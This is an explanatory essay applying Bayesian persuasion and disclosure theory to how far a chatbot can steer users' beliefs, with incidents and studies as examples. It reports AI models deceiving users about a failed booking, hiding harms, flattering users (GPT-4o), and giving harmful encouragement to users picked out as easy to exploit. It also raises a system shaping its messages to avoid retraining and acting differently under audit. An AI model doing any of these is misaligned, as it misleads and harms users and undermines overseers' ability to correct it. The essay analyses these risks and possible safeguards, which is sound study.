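# How Far an Adaptive AI System Can Steer a Person's Beliefs over Repeated Conversations

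## Steering beliefs by choosing what to say: the basic ideas

Every answer a chatbot gives leaves something out and puts something first, and some answers bring up things nobody asked about. These choices can change what a person believes even if everything the chatbot says is true. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the general problem of how one party chooses what to reveal and another draws conclusions from it. Chatbots give this problem a new form because one system can talk with millions of people, keep talking to the same person for months, and adjust to each of them.

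In a clumsy example from May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, began adding remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on other subjects. When asked how often HBO had changed its name, Grok gave the number, then added a paragraph on attacks against white farmers (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). A baseball podcast that asked for a shortstop's statistics received a similar reply, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the words "is this true?" and also received a reply about white genocide (Newsday, 2025). The claim is unfounded. South African police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the motive is mostly theft.

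xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes and users normally don't see. The change, the company said, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish the prompts and to stop employees from altering them without review. Grok gave Fortune a more detailed story, in which its creators had told it to accept the genocide narrative as real, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence. Nor did the replies push very hard: the one about HBO professed skepticism "of both narratives".

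None of this reporting measured whether anyone's beliefs changed. People noticed the steering within hours because it was off topic and nearly identical for everyone. "It doesn't even really matter what you were saying to Grok," Golbeck said. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the political scientists Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) start from this episode but worry about a less noticeable version, in which a company has its chatbot favor some sources or arguments over others. Such a chatbot could wait for a relevant question and say only true things, choosing those most likely to persuade that particular user.

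### Sender, receiver and a single update

Economists call the party that chooses what to reveal the sender and the party whose beliefs or actions it wants to change the receiver. Here the sender is usually an AI system and the receiver its user. The sender's goal may come from an operator's instruction, as it did with Grok, or from training. The probability that the receiver gives a claim before a message is her prior, and the probability she gives it afterwards is her posterior. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

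P(claim | message) = P(message | claim true) × P(claim) ÷ P(message)

Here P(message) is the overall probability of getting that message, counting both the case where the claim is true and the case where it is false.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain supplement improves sleep. She asks a chatbot, which tells her about a clinical trial with a favorable result. If the supplement works, such a trial comes out favorable 80% of the time; if it doesn't, 20% of the time. Her posterior is then

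(0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

One trial has raised her belief from 30% to 63%. The increase comes from the ratio of 80 to 20. A result equally likely either way would have left her at 30%.

But the calculation assumes that the chatbot would have told her about the trial whatever its result. Suppose instead that there are five independent trials, and the chatbot mentions a favorable one whenever it can find one. If the supplement works, at least one of the five almost certainly succeeded. If it doesn't work, there is still a 67% chance that at least one did. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.5, and a user who knows how the chatbot chooses should put the probability that the supplement works at only 39%. She reads the same true sentence in both cases, so the difference of 24 percentage points comes entirely from what she assumes about how the chatbot chose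 it. The sender's plan for which message to send in which circumstances is called its disclosure rule (economists also say "signaling scheme").

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbors

Everyday words for influence overlap in meaning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, uses "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that a person could, unlike coercion, resist at least in theory. The term covers both manipulation and rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A borderline case is a sound argument in technical language that the listener can't follow. The paper classifies this as manipulation in disguise, because she can't evaluate the argument.

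They define an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They admit that manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate persuasion in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits but also shames the client about his body. The shaming is manipulative, but if the client starts exercising, nobody can tell whether the shaming or the evidence caused it.

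Two years later, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, kept manipulation as a subset of persuasion but described it as *deliberately* getting around a person's capacity to reason. Unlike the 2024 wording, this may not cover a language model that picked up guilt-tripping simply because guilt-tripping earned good ratings in training, without anyone having intended it. In their experiments, they avoid the problem by counting visible cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, which doesn't require judging what the model intended.

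Both papers separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation always harms the process because it undercuts the person's own deliberation, even when it fails or leaves her better off. Rational persuasion can still have a harmful outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded with good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to it.

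Both papers treat deception as the kind of manipulation that instills false beliefs. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports clear and unclear examples from one experiment, in which a small language model was trained on the ratings of simulated users. Some of these users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool kept failing and they couldn't see the failures. Sometimes the trained model told the user that the booking had gone through, which is plain deception. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The question asserts nothing false, but it leaves her unaware that the tool has failed, and it seems fair to call that deceptive in effect.

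Selective disclosure means saying only true things while holding back others that matter. El-Sayed and colleagues call it cherry-picking and class it as a change to a person's "choice environment", which they rate as an intermediate risk, below deception and outright manipulative tactics. The true but one-sided answer is the hard case. A student who asks for the best arguments in favor of a tax should get a one-sided answer, but the same text steers someone who asked whether the tax is a good idea. The student knows the answer is partial and can discount it, while the other person may not. The user in the supplement example did discount what she was told, and landed on 39% instead of 63%. In another of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, users were considering something harmful, such as smoking, and the trained model learned to leave out the bad consequences.

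Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and validate what the user has said, whether or not it is correct. It tends to push people further in whatever direction they already lean, rather than toward a fixed belief. In a borderline example, also from El-Sayed and colleagues, an assistant learns that a user doubts that humans cause climate change and shows him less material that contradicts him. The assistant can do this without flattering him or stating a falsehood in any single reply. This is sycophancy carried out by selective disclosure, so both labels apply.

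### Three things people mean by "adaptive"

Grok responded to a dog-show photo and a baseball question with the same talking points, so its outburst was not adaptive. People who call a chatbot adaptive may mean any of three different things.

A chatbot can adjust its arguments within one conversation. If the user objects to an argument about cost, for example, the chatbot can switch to one about fairness in its next message. El-Sayed and colleagues single out this real-time adjustment as one reason that AI persuasion differs from older kinds. Another is that long interactions allow influence to proceed in steps too small to notice.

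An adaptive AI system can also remember a person from one conversation to the next. As of 2026, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Memory changes the information the system has about one user but does not by itself change the underlying model. A separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", lets OpenAI train its models on a user's chats. A user can turn off either memory or training and leave the other on.

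Training on many users' feedback changes the model for everyone. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. Its training had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that such ratings can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Small-scale tests before the launch had looked fine because users seemed to like the model. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

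Over repeated conversations, what matters is whether a system adapts to a particular person. It does this only by adjusting within a conversation or by remembering earlier ones. However, training on feedback pooled across a whole population can teach a model to treat individuals differently. In one version of their experiment, Williams and colleagues simulated therapy-style chats in which as few as 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from cues in their background information, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

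### How researchers measure a change in belief

In the usual experiment, people place themselves on a scale, talk with a chatbot, and then place themselves on the scale again. Akbulut and colleagues, whose nine studies involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, used a scale from 0 to 100 for views on a policy, a split between two investment funds, or a preference between two supplements. They counted a "flip" when someone whose first answer went against the chatbot's assigned side crossed the midpoint of 50. For everyone else, they recorded whether the belief grew stronger.

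A before-and-after difference is not enough to measure persuasion, because people's answers also drift for other reasons, including being asked twice. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group and measure the persuasive effect as the difference between the groups. The size of that effect depends heavily on what the control group does. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group flipped through one-sided cards, so the effect is what a conversation adds to reading slanted material. Velez and colleagues had their control group chat about autumn, so their effect is what a persuasive conversation adds to hearing nothing on the subject. Other things equal, this second effect should be larger.

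Units cause more trouble than they should. Velez and colleagues helpfully report one result in three of them. A single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved people's views by:

- 0.49 points on a five-point scale;
- 0.36 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is a measure of how widely people's answers spread out;
- 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of one of the survey questions, in which supporters count as "yes" and neutral or opposed people as "no".

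The last figure sounds far more dramatic than the other two, partly because someone who goes from neutral to mild support has moved only one step on the scale but counts as a whole new vote. Percentage points are also ambiguous in another way. Researchers often describe an average shift of five points on a 0–100 scale as five percentage points, which could mean that everyone moved by five points or that one person in ten moved by fifty.

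These scales also don't measure the posterior in the theory, which is the probability a person gives to a claim being true. A rating of 70 for a policy expresses how much a person likes it, which depends on her values as well as on what she thinks the policy would do. These experiments are therefore only weak evidence about the theory's limits, unless the researchers ask for probabilities on questions that have a right answer.

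### What would a strategic AI choose to reveal?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, includes this problem in the agenda for its Alignment Project. Current models already show sycophancy and deception, which UK AISI says is arguably a sign of strategic behavior. The central question in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is what a model will disclose and withhold once it acts more strategically than today's models do.

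The agenda points to several bodies of theory. In models of "cheap talk", the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't check it. In models of verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold evidence but can't forge it. In Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender chooses a disclosure rule in advance, and the receiver knows the rule and updates by Bayes' theorem. They worked out exactly how much the sender can achieve in that setting.

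UK AISI then asks how sensitive the model is to its assumptions, and lists multiple dimensions, bounded rationality and errors as things to vary. This matters because the assumptions already failed for the people who asked Grok about baseball on May 14, who did not know what rule lay behind the answer. The list leaves out repeated conversation with the same person, although many people use chatbots that way.

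Another item on the agenda is that developers can retrain an AI system in response to what it has revealed, so a system that is aware of this may choose its messages partly to avoid being changed. This problem has little precedent in economics, where the sender's goal normally stays fixed. UK AISI also asks whether people who know that a misaligned system is trying to deceive them could restrict the form of its messages so that its own best choice is to tell them more.

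## How far one disclosure can move a rational listener

The user in the supplement example discounted a favorable trial because she knew how the chatbot had picked it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender can steer even a listener who always knows how the evidence was picked and who reasons perfectly.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" uses a prosecutor as the sender and a judge as the receiver in its main example. The judge scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor scores 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

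The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge sees which investigation he chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the outcome in full, so he never lies. The investigation is his disclosure rule. The judge acquits everyone if he investigates nothing, and convicts the guilty 30% if his investigation always uncovers the truth.

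He does better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it comes out "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, the results are:

| | Report "guilty" | Report "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 300 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 300 | 400 |
| Judge's posterior for guilt | 50% | 0% |

The judge convicts all 600 defendants with a "guilty" report. She knows that 700 of the 1,000 are innocent, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. But for any one defendant with a "guilty" report, the odds are even, so convicting is as good a bet as acquitting. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor. A false-positive rate slightly below 3/7 gets him almost as many convictions without that assumption.)

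He can't get more convictions than this. If the investigation reported "guilty" for half of the innocent, only 300 of the 650 "guilty" reports would be correct (46%), and the judge would acquit everyone. Reporting "guilty" every time would also fail. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) points out that a judge who knows about such a policy learns nothing from the report and falls back on her prior.

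The judge gains nothing by listening. She gives the right verdict for 700 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has replaced 300 wrongful acquittals with 300 wrongful convictions.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) puts a misaligned AI system in the prosecutor's place. A user faces a list of yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI system has the answers, and its goal is for her to say "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the AI's best rule for choosing its messages leaves her exactly as accurate as if she had never consulted it. If they are related, she may gain something, because a message about one question can also give her information about others. Her accuracy can't exceed 1.5 times what it would be without the AI, and the paper's example reaches about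 1.26 times. In this model, a rational user who knows the AI's rule is never less accurate on average for having listened.

The supplement user also started at 30%. Suppose she buys if her belief that the supplement works reaches 50%. When the chatbot mentioned any favorable trial it could find, her belief rose to only 39%, so she never bought. Now suppose she knows that it mentions one only if at least two of the five trials succeeded. It then mentions one 99% of the time if the supplement works and 26% of the time if it doesn't. A mention raises her belief to 62%, and she buys about 48% of the time. The chatbot sells more because it keeps quiet when the evidence is weak. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who similarly tells some customers frankly that a car isn't for them, which makes the rest trust him more.

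A sender can also use partial disclosure to benefit the receiver. In an example from Dughmi and Xu, an investor cares only about short-term returns, while her adviser cares about the long term. Each of two stocks is equally likely to be a dud, a solid performer, or a stock that shoots up and then collapses. She picks a solid stock a third of the time whether the adviser reveals everything or nothing. But he can recommend the solid stock whenever exactly one of the two is solid, and otherwise recommend one at random. Following his advice is then still her best choice for short-term returns, and she gets a solid stock five times out of nine.

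### Why the prosecutor can't get past 60%

The judge's posterior is 50% in 60% of cases and 0% in the other 40%, which averages out to 30%, her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this requirement Bayes plausibility: whatever the disclosure rule, the receiver's possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. The reason is simple bookkeeping. Multiplying the probability of each message by the posterior it produces gives the probability that the claim is true *and* that message arrives. Adding these up over all messages gives the probability that the claim is true:

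Σ P(message) × P(claim | message) = Σ P(claim and message) = P(claim)

Let q be the share of cases in which the judge's belief reaches 0.5. Those cases contribute at least 0.5 × q to the average belief, and the remaining cases can't contribute less than zero. The average has to be 0.3, so 0.5 × q ≤ 0.3, and q is at most 0.6. By the same argument, if a receiver has prior p and acts once her belief reaches some higher threshold t, the sender can get her to act at most p/t of the time.

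The prosecutor reaches this ceiling by leaving the judge only just willing to convict when she convicts, and certain the defendant is innocent when she acquits. The prosecutor gains nothing if she still suspects a defendant she acquits.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse: for any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, some disclosure rule produces it. Their recipe for the rule is

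P(message | state) = (posterior for that state after the message) × (overall probability of the message) ÷ (prior for that state)

where a state is one of the possible facts of the matter, here guilt or innocence. For a "guilty" report about an innocent defendant, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7, which is 3/7. Bayes plausibility is therefore the *only* constraint that the receiver's rationality puts on her beliefs. The sender can forget about tests and wording, choose the best spread of posteriors, and work backward to the rule.

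### Reading the limit off a graph

The best spread is easy to find on a graph with the judge's belief in guilt, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher. If the judge hears nothing, her belief stays at 0.3, where the payoff is 0.

A rule that moves her to one of two posteriors corresponds to a straight line between two points on this graph, and the sender's average payoff is the line's height at the prior. For the investigation that always finds the truth, the line runs from belief 0 (payoff 0) to belief 1 (payoff 1), and its height at the prior is 0.3. The prosecutor's best investigation gives a steeper line, from belief 0 (payoff 0) to belief 0.5 (payoff 1), with a height of 0.6 at the prior. No other line between two points on the graph is higher there.

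Repeating this for every possible prior gives a new curve, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the original graph. This is the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upward) that never falls below the original, and economists call the construction concavification.

The string's height at the prior is the commitment value, the best average payoff that a sender bound to its rule can get from a fully rational receiver. Lin and Chen (2024) write it as U* in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*. For the prosecutor, U* is 0.6. He would get no convictions by staying silent, so his gain from persuasion, which is the gap between the string and the original graph at the prior, is also 0.6.

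The method is older than the theory of persuasion. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, traces it to the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. The concern was that the American negotiating strategy at a series of arms control conferences might reveal something about the country's arsenal. The drawing is practical only when there are two or three possible states. With more, the same principle holds, but the answer must be computed.

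### When persuasion gains the sender nothing

The sender gains nothing wherever the string touches the original graph, most obviously when the receiver already does what the sender wants. If 60% of defendants were guilty, the judge would convict everyone without further evidence, and any information the prosecutor disclosed could only reduce the number of convictions.

When a sender's payoff rises in direct proportion to the receiver's belief, the graph of payoff against belief is a straight line. Disclosure cannot change a rational receiver's average belief, so it cannot change the sender's average payoff, and no disclosure rule does better or worse than silence. A company that paid its chatbot's developers for each percentage point of belief would get no average increase in belief from fully rational users who knew the disclosure rule. If each further point of belief is worth less to the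 sender than the one before, the graph bends downward, and informing the receiver lowers the sender's average payoff.

Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to lobbying. A politician wants to set a policy at the socially best level, which nobody knows yet, and a lobbyist can pay for a study. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best level and some extreme target of his own. However extreme that target is, he should fund a study that reveals everything if the socially best level gets more than half the weight, and fund nothing if it gets less than half.

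In this example, a lobbyist never gains by slanting a study, but industry-funded studies often seem to favor the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because the intended audience is not fully rational, lobbyists cannot stop themselves from distorting results afterwards, or real payoffs differ from those in the example.

A sender's prospects are much better when the receiver chooses from a limited set of options. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who has any information it would willingly share can then almost always gain, except when the receiver starts out exactly torn between two options. The judge acquits at 30% and would also acquit at 10% or 0%, so the prosecutor can lower her belief in guilt in some cases without changing the verdict, which makes it possible to raise her belief in others. With a very large number of options, the gain may become tiny. This suggests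 that a strategic chatbot has more room to influence a person who must decide whether to buy or how to vote than one who is adjusting an opinion by degrees.

### An average belief is not a limit on action

Bayes plausibility fixes a rational person's average belief, but how often she acts depends on how sure she needs to be before acting. With a prior of 30%, she will act at most a third of the time if she needs to be 90% sure, but can act up to 86% of the time if she needs to be only 35% sure. U* therefore doesn't guarantee that her beliefs won't change. Much of what people do on a chatbot's advice, such as trying a free app, probably takes little conviction.

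The average also covers all the cases the receiver thought possible, including those where the claim is true and those where it is false. Hart and Rinott (2022) show in *Posterior Probabilities* that if a claim is true, a Bayesian's belief in it rises on average under any disclosure rule, unless the messages are uninformative. It follows that if the claim is false, her belief falls on average. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor cares only about convictions, but the judge's average belief in guilt still moves toward the truth, rising from 30% to 50% for guilty defendants and falling to about 21% for innocent ones.

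He still gets 3/7 of the innocent convicted, so a false claim can do well in individual cases. The same arithmetic limits how often this happens. If a rational listener says she is 95% sure, she is right in 95% of such cases, which leaves little room for false claims among them. For a false claim that she initially gives a 30% chance, a sender can bring her:

- to 50% at most 43% of the time;
- to 80% at most 11% of the time;
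- to 95% at most 2% of the time.

These numbers affect how we should interpret experiments. People who believe a true claim more strongly after a chatbot argues for it may be reasoning perfectly well. But if chatbots keep moving people toward false claims on average, those people aren't behaving like the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly write at the end of their paper that systematic harm to receivers would suggest limited rationality.

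### Finding persuasive evidence can be hard

The prosecutor knew every possible investigation and how each would change the judge's beliefs, but a real sender has to search for its material. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats this search as a problem in computer science. The sender has a stock of true facts and may report any selection of them, and the problem is to determine whether some selection would raise the receiver's belief in a claim to a given level.

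Checking one selection is quick, because it only requires calculating the probability of the claim given those facts. Finding a selection that works is harder, because even 30 facts allow more than a billion selections, and each fact can change what the others mean. For example, the defendant's car being outside the shop counts against him until the judge hears that he lives upstairs. Wojtowicz concluded that the problem is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the number of facts grows, unless a conjecture that most computer scientists believe is false.

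His proof of NP-hardness contained a mistake, which Grastien (2025) found in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*. The proof used the case where the sender wants the receiver to be completely certain, which is easy to solve. The sender should report every fact, because each true fact only rules out possibilities, and if all the facts together don't prove the claim, no selection of them will. Grastien gave a new proof that the general problem, with thresholds below certainty, is NP-hard.

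Wojtowicz argues that law, advertising and politics employ many clever people because good arguments take work to find, and that people adopt other people's arguments, even when all the information is public, because checking an argument is easier than coming up with one.

The result offers only weak protection against an AI system, though, because it concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that ordinary cherry-picking is often easy. Each supplement trial counts for or against the claim on its own, so the chatbot only has to pick the favorable ones. A sender also rarely needs the best possible selection.

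Dughmi and Xu found a similar pattern for the harder task of computing the best disclosure rule. An efficient method finds the best rule when the receiver's options are alike and independent. If the options are independent but differ, computing the sender's best possible payoff exactly is NP-hard. Even in the general case, however, an efficient approximation exists if the sender accepts a slightly lower payoff and the receiver follows advice that is very slightly worse than her best choice.

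Wojtowicz's receiver is also more gullible than the judge. She updates on the facts she hears but doesn't account for the sender having chosen them, like a supplement user who takes one favorable trial at face value and raises her belief to 63%. Bayes plausibility does not protect her, so the difficulty of the search may be the main limit on the sender.

### What the limit takes for granted

*Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) puts the standard assumptions compactly: the sender announces a fully binding rule, and everything except the state itself is common knowledge. For a chatbot and its user, this comes to five premises:

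- The sender is bound to its rule. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, break this into three parts: the receiver knows what information the sender set out to gather, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender can't fake any. Without such a commitment, a sender facing a rational receiver can't do better than U*, and may do worse.
- There is one round. The sender discloses once and the receiver acts once. Kamenica notes that follow-up investigations before the verdict change nothing, since the prosecutor could have built them into his original plan.
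- The sender knows the receiver's prior and what she wants. The standard model goes further and gives both of them the same prior. Kamenica reports a result by Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara that, when their priors differ, the sender can nearly always gain from some disclosure, even if the receiver's error already favors the sender. (This holds when her action depends only on the average of what she expects.)
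- The receiver responds optimally. She applies Bayes' theorem without error and then picks the action that is best for her. Small lapses matter little: Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, show that, under natural assumptions, a receiver who only approximately picks her best action leaves the sender's maximum almost unchanged.
- The receiver knows how the sender chooses its messages. Lin and Chen stress how much this asks of her, since she can't work out her posterior without accurate knowledge of both the prior and the rule. The judge could read the prosecutor's list of tests, but a chatbot's user has no such list, let alone a record of what its training has taught it to leave out.

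## Whether the AI system is bound to its disclosure rule

The prosecutor gets 600 convictions out of 1,000 because the law makes him report whatever his investigation finds. If he could write what he liked, he would also write "guilty" in the 400 cases where the investigation's result is "innocent". The judge would expect this, ignore his reports and acquit everyone. She would be right as often as before, but he would lose all 600 convictions.

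*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) shows that his case is typical. When disclosure can help a sender, a sender that speaks only once and isn't bound to its rule almost never reaches the commitment value U*. The best rule nearly always includes some messages that serve the sender better than others, and an unbound sender would always send whichever message serves it best.

### Cheap talk

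The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts, so his unchecked statements carry no information. If the sender's interests are closer to the receiver's, such statements can carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender then reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much to spend on tutoring each month. The right amount for her is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the chatbot's operator would like her to spend $10 more than that. If the chatbot named an exact figure, it would add $10. She would learn to subtract $10, the chatbot would then add $20, and she could not believe any exact figure. But the chatbot can credibly say "under $30" or "over $30", and she then spends the middle of that range, $15 or $65. The operator prefers that she spend $15 when the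 right amount is below $30 and $65 when it is above, so the chatbot gains nothing by misreporting. The cutoff is $30 because the operator's ideal is then $40, which is equally far from $15 and $65.

In the standard version of this example, each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. A $10 conflict then allows at most two ranges, a $1 conflict allows at most seven, and a conflict of $25 or more allows no communication. Under Crawford and Sobel's assumptions, both sides do better on average with more ranges, so the operator's lack of credibility hurts the operator too.

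### Facts that a sender can hide but not fake

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them, but a demonstration or truth-in-advertising laws stop him from misreporting them. For example, headphones might have a tested battery life anywhere from 1 to 10 hours. A seller with 10-hour headphones will publish the figure. A buyer who sees no figure then concludes that the battery lasts 9 hours at most, so sellers with 9-hour headphones publish too, and so on down. In the end, buyers assume the worst when a seller withholds the figure, and sellers disclose everything.

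A prosecutor who already knew the truth and could prove it would be in the same position. He would prove guilt in 300 cases, and the judge would take his silence in the other 700 as a sign of innocence. He would win convictions in 30% of cases, half the rate he gets when the law binds him.

This depends on the buyer being able to tell that the seller is hiding something. Milgrom says that, in effect, she must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* points out that the argument fails when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows. A chatbot that mentions no side effects may have omitted some it found, or may never have looked for any.

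Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. If a chatbot cites three trials out of twenty, a user should likewise assume that the other seventeen are no more favorable than the worst of the three, but she can do so only if she knows they exist.

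A sender that hasn't yet gathered its evidence can do much better, according to Arieli and Stewart. Their sender can't fake results, but no other rule binds it. It designs its tests in private, runs as many as it can, and chooses which results to show the receiver, who doesn't know how many tests it ran.

Suppose the prosecutor has time for either one forensic test or two, with equal probability, and shows the judge only the result he likes best. He chooses a test that flags every guilty defendant and 32% of innocent ones, compared with 43% of innocent ones in his original investigation. But because he sometimes gets a second try, an innocent defendant still ends up with a "guilty" result 43% of the time. Taken at face value, that result would put the probability of guilt at 57%. The judge allows for the cherry-picking and puts it at 50%, which is just enough to convict, so the prosecutor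 again gets 600 convictions.

Arieli and Stewart prove that this works generally under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have a "punishing action", a response that she could reasonably choose under some belief and that the sender never prefers to the outcomes it is aiming for. For example, the judge can acquit if the prosecutor shows her an unexpected test. Such an action always exists when the sender wants the same thing whatever the facts are.

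The prosecutor cannot reach the full 60% conviction rate if there is even a small chance that he has no evidence. His best plan convicts every guilty defendant, but the judge must acquit when he shows her nothing, because otherwise he would hide every bad result. Some guilty defendants therefore go free when he has no evidence to show. A 5% chance of having no evidence lowers his conviction rate only to 57%.

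The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, but not that real people would reach it. The judge has to know how many tests the prosecutor is likely to have run, and chatbot users don't know how many searches the chatbot ran before answering. Still, the result suggests that links to real studies protect users less than they seem to. A user who opens every link is protected from invented evidence, but a chatbot that searches selectively may still steer that user's beliefs as effectively as one bound to a disclosure rule.

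### What could bind a chatbot

In one respect, a language model is easier to bind than a prosecutor. After training, its weights stay the same until the developer changes them, and these numbers determine in advance how likely the model is to give each answer in each situation.

But a fixed rule isn't necessarily credible. A model that says "guilty" every time follows a fixed rule, but a user who knew this would ignore it. If users can't see the rule, their trust can't depend on it, so the developer gains by training the model to exploit whatever trust they have, and sensible users would expect this. The rule has the effect the theory predicts only if it is fixed and users can see it.

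The disclosure rule also depends on more than the model's weights. The change to Grok's system prompt altered its answers overnight, and memory gives a model different information about each user. Publishing the system prompt, as xAI promised to do, would expose crude steering of this kind, but not what training had taught the model to leave out. A published behavior specification might not reveal this either, because it describes what the developer intends the model to do, which may differ from what it does.

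Outside audits come closer to giving users the judge's knowledge of the disclosure rule. An auditor can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and count how often it recommends a product that doesn't work. This gives an estimate of P(message | claim false), which a Bayesian needs to interpret a recommendation. It would be hard to test a human prosecutor this way. The estimate applies to a particular user only if she gets the same model with the same instructions and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. Memory is also a problem, because the auditor doesn't have her chat history.

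### When reputation can replace commitment

A sender that expects to be around for a long time has another reason to be honest, because people who catch it lying may stop listening. Best and Quigley study how far this incentive can replace commitment. In their example, a seller offers a new item each period, and a third of the items are good. Each customer buys only if she thinks the item is at least 50% likely to be good, and afterwards leaves a public review. A seller bound to his rule would recommend every good item and half of the bad ones, and would make a sale two-thirds of the time.

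Without commitment, the seller refrains from recommending everything only because a bad review would lead later customers to ignore him for a while. To deter him from lying, he must lose at least as much from the missed sales as he gained from the lie. But then lying earns him nothing on balance, even when the best rule calls for it. He can therefore average at most one sale in three, the same as if he were completely honest. By the same logic, a prosecutor who relied on his reputation instead of a commitment would win convictions in 30% of cases instead of 60%.

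This assumes that the reviews are always right. If they are sometimes wrong, customers will sometimes punish an honest seller, and his best average falls further:

| Accuracy of reviews | Best average sales rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 75% | 22% |
| 60% | 11% |

Best and Quigley prove that repetition fully replaces commitment for a patient sender only if the receivers learn the facts perfectly afterwards and the sender's best rule always produces the same message from the same facts. The prosecutor's rule fails the second condition because it reports only some innocent defendants as guilty.

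They also describe two remedies. In the first, the seller looks at a coin under a cup before he speaks, and recommends a bad item only if the coin shows heads. The customer then lifts the cup, so everyone can check whether the seller kept to his rule. If reviews are accurate, this restores the full two-thirds. A chatbot could presumably do something similar by locking in a random number before it answers and revealing it later.

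The second remedy works even when reviews contain errors. A rating service shows customers only whether the seller's current rating is good or bad. It tests his record after a long run of sales, and customers don't know when the next test is due. The seller can then get as close as he likes to two-thirds. *Persuasion for the long run*, the later version of the paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, concludes that coarse summary records can support Bayesian persuasion without loss, whereas full public records often require punishment that lowers payoffs.

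Best and Quigley compare this to a 2002 rule by a US financial industry body requiring brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and share prices began to respond more strongly to them. An operator could likewise publish how often its chatbot recommends the operator's own products.

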